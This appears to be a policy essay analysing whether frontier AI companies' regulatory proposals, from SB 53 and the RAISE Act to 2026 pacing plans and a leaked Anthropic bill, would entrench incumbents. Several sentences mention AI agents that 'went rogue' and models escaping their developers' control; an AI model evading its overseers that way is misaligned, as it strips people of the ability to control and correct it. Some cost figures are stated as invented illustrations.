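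Sacks replied that any agency would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would wait for approval while China went ahead. Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation. He wrote that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow plenty of rules and big chains probably find compliance easier.

The restaurant comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant is cheap. Sacks's approval queue is a more serious worry for AI. A company with several models on sale can wait three months for approval of the next one, while a startup with a single model may run out of money. Whether that would happen depends on which companies need approval.

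### Where the lines are

Legislators and Anthropic have set different thresholds for which companies the rules cover. Most of the rules start with computing power, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and add a financial threshold. The table shows how they would apply to a hypothetical startup with $50 million in revenue. The startup has spent $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and it spends $400 million a year on research.

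| Rule | Who bears the full duties | The invented startup |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million | Fully covered |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Developers that pass 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in revenue | Light duties |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first signed | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Fully covered |
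| RAISE Act, as amended | Developers that pass 10^26 operations and have $500 million in revenue | Light duties |
| Anthropic's testing proposal, June 2026 | Developers that pass 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Exempt |

SB 1047 had no revenue test, so it would have treated a well-funded startup like a large company. Amodei says Anthropic objected to the bill's lower threshold. His word "completely" is slightly inaccurate for this bill too, because it would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers planned to train a covered model.

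New York's original RAISE Act also used spending on computing. According to JD Supra, it covered smaller models trained on the output of larger ones if the computing cost more than $5 million, and it exempted universities doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments replaced the computing-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for any later one.

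Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework, written mainly for the federal government, that is much stricter than SB 53 for the companies it covers. Those companies would have to test for four catastrophic risks, engage an independent evaluator, publish a risk report every six months and run a security programme that could withstand attacks by insiders. The government would have some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. Companies outside the thresholds would have none of these duties, so "completely exempt" fits this proposal better than it fits the California law Amodei was defending.

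### What SB 53 asks of three companies

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers of developers. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer".

A company in the upper tier, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for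 each violation.

The startup with $50 million in revenue is exempt from most of that. But it must still publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving the company's website and contact details and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers, and it must tell them their rights.

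A third company builds a legal assistant on a model it rents from OpenAI. It has no duties under the law, even if it earns $2 billion a year, because it has not trained a frontier model. New York's law explicitly excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models from its definition of frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

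So Amodei's statement that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below the revenue line is false. The error is small in practice, because the startup's report would fit on one page and the civil penalties apply only to large developers. The startup would still face some legal risk, since an employee who suffers retaliation can sue any frontier developer and recover legal fees. The Assembly committee had described the lower tier as a baseline for all frontier developers.

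### How the cost falls

Suppose the full duties cost $10 million a year and the light ones $200,000 (both figures are invented). The largest company in the table below has annualized revenue of $65 billion, the figure Kahn cites for Anthropic.

| Company | Revenue | Share of revenue if everyone has the full duties | Share under SB 53's two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest frontier company | $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |
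| Company just over the line | $510 million | 2% | 2% |
| Startup with a very large model | $50 million | 20% | 0.4% |

The exemption removes nearly all of the startup's burden, but the startup still pays a larger share of its revenue than the giant does. SB 53 therefore favours challengers only in comparison with a law that treats every company alike. In the last column, the company just over the line fares worst, with a burden about 130 times Anthropic's as a share of revenue. This makes SB 53 less a barrier to entry than a cost of growth, because most of the burden applies only after a company's revenue reaches half a billion dollars.

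Compliance also costs little compared with training. For the startup that spent $150 million on one model, $200,000 is about 0.1 percent of that, and the full $10 million would be under 7 percent. Amodei argues that AI concentrates power because it is expensive to build, regardless of what governments do, and these proportions support his argument for a disclosure law like SB 53.

SB 53 doesn't support his claim that Anthropic's proposals slow the frontier companies down. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A law that requires what a company already does will do little to slow that company down. Anthropic said it wanted the law because competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. That is a respectable reason for holding Anthropic's largest rivals to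 the practices Anthropic already follows, but it has little to do with helping startups. The testing proposal of June 2026 could slow the leading companies, because a regulator might stop them from releasing a product.

### Can the exemptions last?

As computing gets cheaper, a compute threshold that only the largest companies can reach today may come within a startup's reach. On chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the price of an operation halves every two years, the same run will cost about $17 million after six years.

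Under SB 53, cheaper computing would bring more startups into the light tier, but the revenue threshold would still keep them out of the heavy tier. SB 1047 also set a cost threshold of $100 million, so training runs that became cheaper than that would have fallen outside its scope. A threshold based only on computing operations would protect small companies least, which is a good reason to combine it with a revenue or cost threshold.

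As training methods improve, however, a dangerous model may need fewer than 10^26 operations and so fall outside the law. Anthropic warned of this when it endorsed SB 53, and nine months later it proposed a threshold of 10^25. It also suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions, but only legislators can adopt them.

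Thresholds based on money can also catch startups. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, told WIRED (2026) that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching $500 million in revenue. The magazine's reporter, Maxwell Zeff, named three that might do so fairly soon: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, each of which has raised billions of dollars. Anthropic's alternative test, $1 billion a year in research and development spending, could cover such a company before it had sold anything. These few companies are wealthy enough to afford an evaluator, but they are also the startups most likely to compete with Anthropic.

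The executives' own warnings weaken the case for exempting smaller companies more than any of this does. If advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon, a small company's model could too. Newsom made this point when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups used it against SB 53, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The three groups, whose members include some very large companies, wanted the law to consider a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

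Fernandez accepts this logic and told WIRED that state rules should cover models once their capabilities "rise to a certain level", however the developer built them. SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. An executive who defends exempting small companies because their models are weaker can't promise that the exemption will last once those models catch up, unless he also thinks the danger is exaggerated.

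Legislatures can change these exemptions. So far, California and New York have both moved their revenue thresholds in small companies' favour, but the duties on companies above the thresholds are growing. Anthropic now calls the 2025 laws insufficient, and the federal bill it circulated in October 2026 would have overridden some state laws. Its June proposal is also the first in this dispute that would create an agency powerful enough to be worth capturing in the strict sense. Anthropic anticipated this and suggested court review, equal treatment of models with equal capabilities, and limits on the agency's discretion.

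### Open-weight models

A revenue threshold does little for a large company that gives its models away, or for a small one whose model approaches the frontier. In his post, Amodei supported testing open-weight models as they near the frontier. He said good rules would leave room for these models while addressing their particular risks. Fernandez told WIRED that Anthropic had not singled out open models in any law it had endorsed.

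SB 53's duties don't depend on whether a developer releases its weights, but identical rules can still affect open and closed developers differently. One remedy in Anthropic's proposal is an order, in extreme cases, to restrict access to a model already in use. OpenAI could comply by switching off a service, but a developer could not recall a model that people had downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore have reason to block the release of an open model.

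Companies that keep their weights secret have an obvious interest in how open-weight models are regulated. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that the two companies compete fiercely for customers but jointly warn policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It added that more scrutiny of those models would benefit them both. OpenAI's people once spoke openly about their competitive reasons for secrecy. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said OpenAI offered its strongest models only as services partly to protect intellectual property. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said the same year that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", in remarks that Fortune reproduced, though he expected the safety reason to grow.

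OpenAI's position has become more mixed since then. TechRadar notes that it has released two open-weight models, while Anthropic has released none, and that in August 2026 Altman criticised people who would trade away a lot of liberty for safety. The promise to spare competitors is least convincing on open models, because the exemptions depend on size, while the companies' warnings apply regardless of size.

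### The laws the companies fought

Frontier companies have opposed heavy regulation, which would be strange if they wanted it as a barrier to competitors. OpenAI has the longest record of resistance. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to weaken the AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. In May 2023, days after asking the Senate to introduce licensing, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark.

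SB 1047 was the strictest of the American bills described here. It would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut a model down, and outside audits. A first offence that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it.

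Anthropic's support for SB 1047 was also qualified. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and to limit the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. Legislators made several of the changes, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. He later described the company's attitude as "ambivalent", which is accurate.

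The Assembly committee's list of supporters and opponents of SB 53 doesn't include OpenAI, but in August 2025 the company had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European arrangements. The final law accepts a federal standard only in place of its incident-reporting rules. The bill's opponents got more of what they wanted. The committee recorded that legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at the revenue rate Kahn cites.

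This record counts against the cruder version of the capture charge, that AI companies want regulation in order to hold back smaller rivals. SB 1047 would have imposed costly rules on frontier companies, and smaller developers would have struggled to meet them if they crossed the bill's threshold. Most frontier companies still tried to stop it, evidently because they thought it would cost them more than they would gain from a barrier to competitors. The record better fits the rival theory that companies call for regulation but resist specific bills.

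It may count against sincerity for the same reason. Someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe might be expected to accept an imperfect law. Kwon's preference for federal rules is a reasonable answer, and many people who worry about AI share it. But when Altman had a chance to ask the Senate for federal rules in May 2025, he spoke instead of the need for more chips, data, energy and supercomputers, Fortune (2025) reports. He told the senators that requiring government approval before companies released models would be disastrous for American leadership. He had proposed something close to that requirement when he testified two years earlier.

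Altman has since changed his position again. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (July 2026) reported that he backed legislation to slow AI development after two of OpenAI's agents went rogue. He may have changed his mind each time because the evidence changed. A critic will notice that he also asked for licences when Congress was not close to requiring them, and opposed them when the administration did too.

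Companies have most readily agreed on laws that require little more than they already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills up to June 2026, found that modest laws mirroring industry practice had passed while the most demanding versions had failed. Illinois went a step further with SB 315, which requires outside audits of whether the largest developers follow their own safety policies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI's endorsement is consistent with Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, that independent audits were "very important". Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took the two companies' endorsements as a sign that frontier companies did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

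Opponents of the Illinois bill included a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture firm, although the bill exempts almost every startup the firm has invested in. But the firm's investments include Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, the three challengers that Zeff thought might outgrow the exemption.

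## Would a slowdown protect the companies already in front?

A company that complies with a disclosure law such as SB 53 can still decide what to release and when. In 2026 executives began asking for rules that would restrict this choice by requiring tests before release, creating a body to set the testing standards, and slowing development.

These requests made the charge of regulatory capture more serious. An exemption can spare a small company the cost of reporting, but a limit on how capable the best models may be, or when they may go on sale, could determine which company leads even if complying cost nothing.

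David Sacks had already made this version of the charge in March 2026. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would have to ask Washington before releasing a model or selling AI chips abroad. He conceded that the company's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, so his objection doesn't depend on anyone being insincere.

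### The proposals

By mid-July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a plan, and Axios matched each one to an existing regulator. Amodei's resembled the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, because a federal agency could block a model's release from the first day. Altman's resembled the International Atomic Energy Agency, with a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also published a blueprint in June for a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws.

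Hassabis's July plan, set out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would create a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier-class model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Models below the frontier, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt.

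In September, after a summer of incidents involving rogue AI agents, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slowing frontier AI development. He wanted outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies would continue training models but would have to take enough time to make each one safe.

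His November essay turned this into principles for legislation. In *AI*, a newsletter article on the essay, Parekh (2026) says the rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Government or licensed private testers could block a model's training or release. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next. Capability thresholds would also stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety had not improved to match.

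In an August post on X, Amodei argued that restraining only "the very best models" would hurt the frontier laboratories' business interests and help their challengers, including those with open-weight models.

### When a cap on the leaders helps challengers

Amodei's argument is sound if challengers can make progress on their own and the cap does not apply to them. Changing either condition changes the result, as a hypothetical race shows. Each point in the race represents a month of progress at today's speed. The leader has 100 points and the challenger has 88, so the challenger is a year behind. A rule then halves the leader's speed for two years.

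| What happens | Leader after two years | Challenger after two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 124 | 112 | 12 |
| Only the leader slows, and the challenger does its own research | 112 | 112 | 0 |
| Only the leader slows, and the challenger copies what the leader did a year earlier | 112 | 106 | 6 |
| Both slow | 112 | 100 | 12 |

The second row is the case Amodei describes, and the leader does lose its whole advantage. In the third row, the challenger relies on studying the leader's products and publications. It gains for a year while it works through what the leader achieved before the rule, then slows down too, so the gap halves but never closes.

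The last row should worry critics most. The gap is still 12 points, but at half speed it takes two years to cover instead of one. A rule that slowed everyone equally would therefore double the leader's head start, measured in time.

Which row applies depends largely on what "near" means. The November principles cover companies at or near the frontier, a wider group than the developers of "the very best models" in Amodei's August post. According to Parekh, Amodei has said that the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If "near" means within six months, the rules could cover nearly every American company with a realistic chance of taking the lead. Hassabis's exemption works similarly. The body he proposes would update its benchmarks as AI improves, so a company would stay exempt only until it caught up.

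A cap that helps a challenger draw level may still stop it from going ahead. If the challenger moves at one and a half times the leader's original speed, then without a cap it catches up after two years and leads by 6 points after three. If the cap halves the leader's speed, the challenger catches up after one year, but the cap then applies to both and they remain tied. If the danger comes from the model, whoever builds it, a safety rule has to limit the challenger too, so it helps challengers only until they reach the frontier.

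A threshold based on safety might disadvantage latecomers less than one based on speed. The first company to reach it would have to work out how to make its model safe, and the next might be able to use the same methods. Amodei expects companies to adopt safety techniques that others publish. But a latecomer would still need enough safety researchers to apply them, and the leaders have been hiring such researchers for years.

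The September essay weakens the August answer in another way. In it, Amodei says coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but in August he had said pacing would hurt their business. Both statements can be true if he means the leaders would keep their positions relative to one another while losing ground to everyone behind them. Pacing would then protect the leaders from their closest rivals, which is much of what they would want from a slowdown.

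Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to his plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. He thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would want to revise any that got in its way. He argues that good intentions predictably shift to suit a founder's commercial interests.

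The dates fit Karpf's suspicion. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, OpenAI led the field. Amodei now writes that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. That is a good reason, and many researchers would accept it. A slowdown also became attractive to him when Anthropic had a lead to keep. "All" is too strong, though, because a rule that bound only the best models would restrict Anthropic more than any other company while it was ahead.

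### Waiting for permission while China catches up

Sacks's "DMV for AI" objection is that models would queue for approval. Hassabis's plan limits the voluntary review to 30 days, but sets no deadline for the compulsory tests that would follow. The queue would matter less for competition if every frontier developer waited equally long than if testers were scarce and took the best-known companies first. Publishing the order of testing would help, as would setting a date after which a company could release its model unless the testers objected.

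The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies the fixed-cost argument to independent testing, which it says only wealthy companies could afford. Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would supply most of the budget, but he does not say whether companies would pay in proportion to revenue or pay a flat fee for each model.

Familiarity with the tests could be a bigger advantage. Hassabis wants the body to develop its first tests in consultation with the frontier laboratories, whose engineers would learn what the testers were looking for. A newcomer would face the same tests without that knowledge. Hassabis sees part of this problem and wants the body to eventually write tests that no laboratory has seen.

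The executives can fairly reply to Sacks that companies were already waiting for government permission. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that in June the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's strongest models, and that the company negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode a wake-up call. A startup without lobbyists would probably do worse in such negotiations than under written rules, so formal testing might favour incumbents less than improvised testing does.

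Sacks also says that China would not adopt the same constraints and would gain on the United States. Kahn replies that some Chinese AI laws, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. His reply shows that China regulates AI, but it doesn't address whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. In the hypothetical race above, a leader at half speed would lose a six-month lead within a year to a rival moving at full speed.

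Amodei answers the capture charge by saying that a slowdown would let the companies behind catch up, which is awkward because some of them are Chinese. He tries to prevent those companies from benefiting by combining pacing with tighter export controls, so that they would lack the chips to take advantage. Sacks's position is awkward too. If he fears both that a slowdown would keep the leading companies in front and that China would overtake them, he has to assume that the rules would hold back American challengers but not Chinese ones. A purely domestic law could have that effect, but Hassabis's tests would apply to any frontier model in the American market, wherever its developer was based.

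Sacks has a stronger case on open models. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that he called Hassabis's plan a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" on a podcast. Sacks expects voluntary standards to become law, and then to shut open models out of the market because nobody can monitor or withdraw them after release. Hassabis says openly that voluntary review could soon become compulsory, but he would also apply the tests to open and closed models alike. Amodei's claim that pacing helps open-weight developers holds while they are behind, but may fail when they reach the frontier.

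### An agreement among rivals

Amodei's September plan depended on competing companies agreeing to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk responded favourably on the day it appeared. According to Parekh, so did Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, disagreed.

Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their argument that subscribers get less for their money when companies agree to progress more slowly than competition would dictate. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the lawyers built the complaint from the executives' public statements. That may be a weakness,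 since several rivals can praise the same essay without agreeing to do anything.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* explains that a frontier model earns back much of its training cost in the few months before competitors match it, so each week of delay is expensive. This seems to support the executives, though that depends on who else is delayed.

A company that slows down alone gives up profit, but it may earn more if its competitors slow down too. For example, a hypothetical model might cost $3 billion to train and earn $1 billion a month until a rival's better model replaces it. If that happens after five months, the profit is $2 billion. If the developer alone waits an extra month before release, the model sells for four months and the profit falls to $1 billion. If all the rivals agree to space their releases seven months apart, it sells for seven months and the profit rises to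 $4 billion.

A company outside the agreement could undermine this arrangement by releasing a better model after five months. So the executives' answer and the cartel objection both depend on whether outside companies can reach the frontier. The leaders gain little from slowing together if they can, but otherwise customers have to pay for older models because there is no better alternative.

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman disagreed, saying OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it began. The request then seems to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According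 to the headline, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

The argument for some antitrust relief is serious. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that competition pressures laboratories to neglect safety, and that fear of antitrust action may stop them from testing models together or sharing information even when the public would benefit. The legal publication Lawfare has suggested that Congress could copy an existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Officials could also announce that they would judge honest safety work by the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without this weighing.

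Those proposals suit safety research much better than pacing. Companies can share a method for detecting deceptive models and still compete to sell the best model, but an agreement on how fast their models may improve limits the product itself. Lawfare says the antitrust problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

The companies could avoid the cartel problem by asking the government to set the pace, since American antitrust law generally leaves competitors free to lobby together for a statute. Amodei's November essay moves in this direction. A government limit would remove the need for a private agreement, but people who worry about regulatory capture would then ask how much the companies had influenced that limit.

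### The bill that leaked

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress in confidence. A company's private proposal is better evidence of what it wants than a public essay, although a draft meant to win votes may leave out things the company would like.

Anthropic's draft bill is nearly the opposite of the strict permit system we would expect if Sacks were right about the company. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal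 court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). No other agency could suspend the model.

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would set requirements for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

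The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier. The FRONTIER Act did much the same, but Anthropic's version would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim did say the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

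*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply posted by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. He said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. The thresholds for harm came from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the role of the courts because a power to halt models needed protection against abuse, but said the bar must not be so high that the government could never use that power.

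He conceded most on state laws. He said the wording on them was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it to make clear that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He also pointed out that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that put no limit on state regulation.

Six weeks later Amodei went further than Cimino had. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to do more in most areas. He added that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for careless harm. Under his proposal, testers would also have to belong to the government or hold a licence, which the October draft had not required. These changes answer several of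 the critics' complaints, but they come from an essay rather than a bill, and the company's next draft will show whether it wants them in law.

The leaked bill is poor evidence for the charge that Anthropic wants heavy regulation to keep out competitors, because a startup with a frontier model could have complied with it as easily as Anthropic. The bill better fits the rival theory that companies call for regulation in public but prefer it to be light. Hashim suggests another explanation, that Anthropic may have worried more about officials abusing their power than about competition, because the government had recently frozen its models without warning. Any of these motives could have produced a bill that safety advocates thought too weak.

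### Who would pay and choose the evaluators

Strictly speaking, regulatory capture requires a regulator, and the 2026 proposals would create several bodies that might qualify. Under the leaked draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but the companies they examined could pay them. As safeguards, the draft would bar payment that depended on the results and require evaluators to report any imminent danger they found to the department within 72 hours.

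The rule on payment stops a company from offering an evaluator a bonus for a pass, but the company could still hire a more accommodating evaluator the following year. Mowshowitz assumes that the company would choose its own evaluator. The government would then be relying on evaluators with a reason to please the companies they audit. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

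Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, under threat of heavy fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in scandal. The November proposal partly addresses his objection because it would legally require evaluators.

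Compulsion would not solve the problem of pay, however. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that, while sitting beside Anthropic staff with the same skills, will eventually apply to join them. If evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He also cites a critic who says that METR, the research organisation Amodei gave as an example of an evaluator, is understaffed and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Banning evaluators from joining a company for a few years after evaluating it would reduce the temptation, but make it harder to recruit good people.

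Hassabis's standards body would handle this better in some respects. Companies would fund it but not hire their own testers, so none could shop around for a lenient one. He wants it to have a large budget to attract leading experts and pay for computing. He told Axios that most board members should be independent, with others representing industry, government and open-source developers. The federal government would oversee the body. But the people best qualified to be independent experts have often worked with the laboratories or trained their staff, and Hassabis does not explain who would appoint them.

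The two designs would favour incumbents in different ways. Evaluators whom the companies choose and pay are likely to be too easy on everyone, but a challenger could hire the same evaluators, so they would do little to keep new companies out. A single standards body could be much stricter, and companies could not go elsewhere. If the leading companies gained control of it, they could use it to delay a competitor's model.

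## Would they rather not say it, and would silence be better for business?

Several AI executives say they take no pleasure in warning the public that their own products could be dangerous, and that a cynical company would keep quiet. If warnings lose a company money, this is a good answer to the hype charge, because no company would choose an advertisement that puts buyers off. It is a weaker answer to the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted protective rules might accept some lost sales, and a frightened public would help it get those rules.

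### Reluctance and duty

Amodei makes the clearest disclaimer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He wrote that he had warned about job losses so that governments and companies could adapt, not because he was trying to be a "prophet of doom". He called lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous".

Amodei had been less measured a year earlier, when he said in a podcast interview that he got "very angry when people call me a doomer" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent over the next three or four years, so he has a personal reason to want faster medical research. He said he felt obliged to warn about AI because the world could be so good if people got everything right, and he wished more people in the debate were "willing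 to go against their interest".

Amodei has also described openness as a duty. On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, he said AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew about dangers and didn't talk about them. Someone who believes this might speak reluctantly, out of duty, but might also speak out of self-interest. Those companies made a lot of money from silence for years and then faced enormous legal bills, so a farsighted executive with no conscience might disclose a danger early to avoid the same outcome.

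Hassabis's reluctance was about wording. In May 2023 he, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hassabis told his biographer that he had "thought long and hard about signing that one" and would have liked another sentence on AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the view that there was no risk at all, which he associated with LeCun.

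Jack Clark wrote in his October 2025 essay that he had come to his view of AI uneasily, as a former journalist with a sceptical temperament. Suleyman complained in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that powerful people tended to turn away from the dark forecasts he presented to them, a habit he called "pessimism aversion". Altman has sounded less reluctant. He told ABC News in March 2023 that people should be happy OpenAI was a little bit scared of its own technology, presenting the fear as a reason to trust the company.

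An executive may wish a danger weren't real yet be glad to talk about it, or dislike talking about it while his company profits from what he says. Executives can claim to be reluctant whether or not they are, but outsiders can check, at least roughly, whether the warnings hurt the company's business. The warnings themselves are evidence of sincerity only if they hurt the business.

### Why people believe a speaker who stands to lose

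Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested the underlying idea in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Participants read an argument about how much power the courts should have. Some believed it came from a prosecutor, and others from a criminal called Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. When the criminal argued for weaker courts, he persuaded almost nobody. When he argued for stronger ones, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor, although his reputation was no better.

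Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken explored why speakers are more persuasive when they take an unexpected position in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Their participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment from an industrial polluter. Some learned that he had a background in business or was addressing a business audience, so they expected him to take the company's side. When he didn't, they were more likely to think that the facts had convinced him, and they changed their own opinions more.

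The effect depends on the audience knowing where the speaker's interest lies. Everybody could see that a criminal would suffer under stronger courts, but people disagree about where an AI executive's interest lies. Days after Anthropic released a major update to Claude, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs. CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* compared this to the head of a soda company announcing that soda-making technology was about to ruin the economy. To CNN's writer, the forecast felt "more like an ad than a PSA". A reader who agrees will discount Amodei's warning as self-serving, like a criminal's argument for weaker courts.

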